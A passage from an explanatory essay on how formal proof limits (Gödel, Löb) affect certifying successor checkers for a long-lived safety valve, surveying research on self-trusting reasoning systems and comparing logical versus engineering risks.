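The obvious solution is to give the successor a weaker logic. The logics form a sequence that starts with T₀, and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus every statement of the form "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ". If T₀'s axioms are true, so are all the added statements. A machine that uses T₅ can approve one that uses T₄, and so on down to T₀, which can't approve a successor in this way. This loss of strength is a serious flaw for a machine meant to improve itself indefinitely. It matters less for a plant with a fixed lifetime, which could start at T₅₀₀₀ and make 5,000 replacements.

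Later proposals either add a strong assumption or drop standard rules. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar built a principle for inferring φ from "HOL proves φ". It requires assuming a large cardinal, an infinite set far bigger than HOL can prove to exist. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this as a simpler assumption than the one in Kumar's earlier work. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) drops some of the standard rules about knowledge and belief from which Löb's theorem follows.

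Others replace proof with probability. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to machines that reason probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which machines that maximise expected value would keep their properties from one generation to the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats full certification of a successor as impossible and proposes only approximate trust over a limited period. Relying on this in a safeguard would add another per-update error to estimate.

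### Whether the valve has this problem

The valve's code counts keys and doesn't prove anything. For each update, the old checker needs a proof that the new program meets the specification, and neither Gödel's nor Löb's theorem rules out such a proof.

When the engineers replace the checker, they can prove that the new one approves only code that the logic T proves safe. They can't prove in T that all such code is safe, because T would have to prove that its own safety proofs are sound. But they already rely on T every time they install an update, so the new checker doesn't require any more trust in T.

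The obstacle would return if the safeguard acted on its own proofs. Suppose a DNA screening system wrote its own screening rules and applied any that it could prove safe in T. To approve that system in advance, the old checker would need to prove that every rule provably safe in T is safe, which Löb's theorem rules out. The plant can avoid this by treating each new rule as a separate update that takes effect only after the existing checker accepts a proof of its safety.

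*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a similar approach for self-modifying machines, in which the successor can think but not act, perhaps by restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. The drawback is that the system can't adopt a stronger logic by itself. This is acceptable for a safeguard, because people should make that decision anyway.

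### Limits from logic and limits from engineering

| What the plant wants to prove | Does logic prevent it? | What else can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An update meets its specification | No, if the proof exists in T | The specification is wrong |
| A new checker accepts only what T proves | No | The proof is too large, or the compiler or processor is faulty |
| Everything T proves is true | Yes, without an extra assumption | The formal definition of truth has a mistake |
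| A stronger logic that proves T consistent is itself consistent | Yes | Nobody has used the new logic for long |

The engineering limits have caused far more trouble so far, since Lean's soundness bugs were programming mistakes and not contradictions in its logic.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10⁻⁵ chance that T contains a contradiction that would let a bad update through. Keeping T for 10,000 years then adds 0.001% to the valve's total chance of failure. The hundred replacements in the earlier example, each with a 10⁻³ chance of a fatal fault, add about 9.5%. If fidelity proofs removed nine-tenths of that risk, the replacements would still add about 1%, mostly from compilers, processors and mistakes in the theorems' statements. Adopting a stronger logic every century, each with its own 10⁻⁵ chance of such a contradiction, would add only about 0.1%.
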